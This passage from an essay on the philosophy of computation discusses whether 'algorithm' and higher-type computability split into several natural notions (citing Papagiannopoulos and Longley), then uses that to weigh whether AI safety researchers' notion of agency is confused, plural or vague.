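The word "algorithm" seems to name two concepts. *Computing, Modelling, and Scientific Practice* (Papagiannopoulos 2018), a dissertation, reaches a slightly different conclusion from the same philosopher's later *Unrealistic Models*, which uses another spelling of the name. The dissertation argues that the rival models show "algorithm" isn't a single sharp concept. Either mathematicians use the word in more than one way, or it has *open texture*, meaning that our use of it doesn't determine an answer in every unforeseen case. Papagiannopoulos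 leans toward open texture. But the informal concept of an effective method does exclude BSS machines, because nobody with pencil and paper can compare two infinite decimals in one step. In numerical analysis, "algorithm" seems to mean something else, a recipe whose basic steps are exact arithmetic operations.

### Functions that take functions as inputs

Computability also splits into several notions when the inputs are functions. A *functional* takes a function as its input, as when we calculate the area under a curve, and a higher-level functional can take another functional. Longley (2003), in *Notions of Computability at Higher Types I*, surveys fifty years of attempts to say which functionals are computable. A definition has to specify whether the inputs can be any functions or only computable ones, whether a program can read an input function's code or only request its values, and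 whether it can request several values in parallel. Longley doubts that there is a clear informal concept that could settle these questions.

The first choice alone produces two incomparable notions. For example, the input might be an infinite sequence of left and right turns through a maze. Logicians can construct a maze that has paths of every finite length and whose layout a program can generate. Every computable sequence of turns through it eventually reaches a dead end, but some uncomputable sequence never does. If inputs must be computable, a simple program can always count the turns before the dead end, but the program sometimes runs forever if any sequence is allowed.

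Another functional, one level higher, takes a functional on sequences of turns as its input. It has to find a number of opening turns that is always enough to determine the input functional's value. If functionals must give an answer for every sequence, computable or not, after reading finitely many turns, such a number always exists and a program can find it. But if functionals have to work only on computable sequences, the maze functional is a permitted input, and no number of opening turns is enough for it because the maze has paths of every length. So under each notion, something is computable that isn't computable under the other.

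Longley (2007), in *On the ubiquity of certain total type structures*, reports that practically every known plausible definition of a computable functional leads to one of only six classes. Two contain functionals that always give an answer, and four allow functionals that sometimes don't. Longley also proves that, once we fix which inputs are allowed, a large family of constructions for the first kind must lead to one of the same few classes. Other details, such as how a program represents a function, don't affect which class results. This is good evidence that those classes are natural, because the theorems cover constructions nobody had tried.

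The result doesn't extend to everything we might call computation. Longley thinks it is unclear whether there are a few natural notions of computation or an unlimited range of plausible ones when a program's behavior can depend on how its input function is written. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes the whole field as having a "Church-Turing anti-thesis", because some of its notions are strongly incompatible.

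### Confused, plural or vague?

AI safety researchers often say that "we are confused about agency", and some take the lack of an agreed definition as a sign of this. The essay *We are confused about agency* disputes the claim, and its comments contain some of the best arguments for each side.

The case for confusion is that people who lack an important idea usually can't tell. The essay points to a large literature on agency, spread across fields that share powerful concepts such as probability. A commenter replied that one could have said the same of biology before Darwin. Another said that expected utility maximization, the current standard theory, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory remains to be found. Similarly, physicists before Einstein had many accurate equations involving space and time but misunderstood both.

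In the essay's view, agency is more like life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and some mechanisms, such as DNA, but they work in many different ways, and biologists can understand them without reducing life to one formula. Similarly, expected utility may be a good theory of ideal agents, while agents with limited computing power need several theories for different purposes. A commenter objected that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. That is a reasonable requirement, but as the essay's author replied, it doesn't show that a clean theory exists.

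A third view is that some useful concepts have no precise definition to discover. Crablike bodies have evolved several times, and biologists can study why without deciding exactly which animals are crabs. If "agent" is like "crab", we may still need a sharp boundary for a particular theorem or law, but we would choose it, as astronomers chose a definition of "planet".

Further results could help decide between these views. If researchers are confused about agency, someone should find a definition that explains the existing ones as special cases and convincingly settles whether the thermostat is an agent. If agency is plural, each rival definition should turn out to be equivalent to others that were motivated separately, as happened with the classes of computable functionals. If agency is vague, small changes to a definition should keep producing new extensions, none of which recurs.

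Real-number and higher-type computability now fit the plural view best, but showing this took decades of work. The two formal definitions that conflict on the thermostat date from 2022 and 2024, and neither has a comparable set of equivalents, so the conflict is only weak evidence for any of the three views. The essay also accepts that researchers are confused about narrower questions that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for one system to reliably allow another to correct it.
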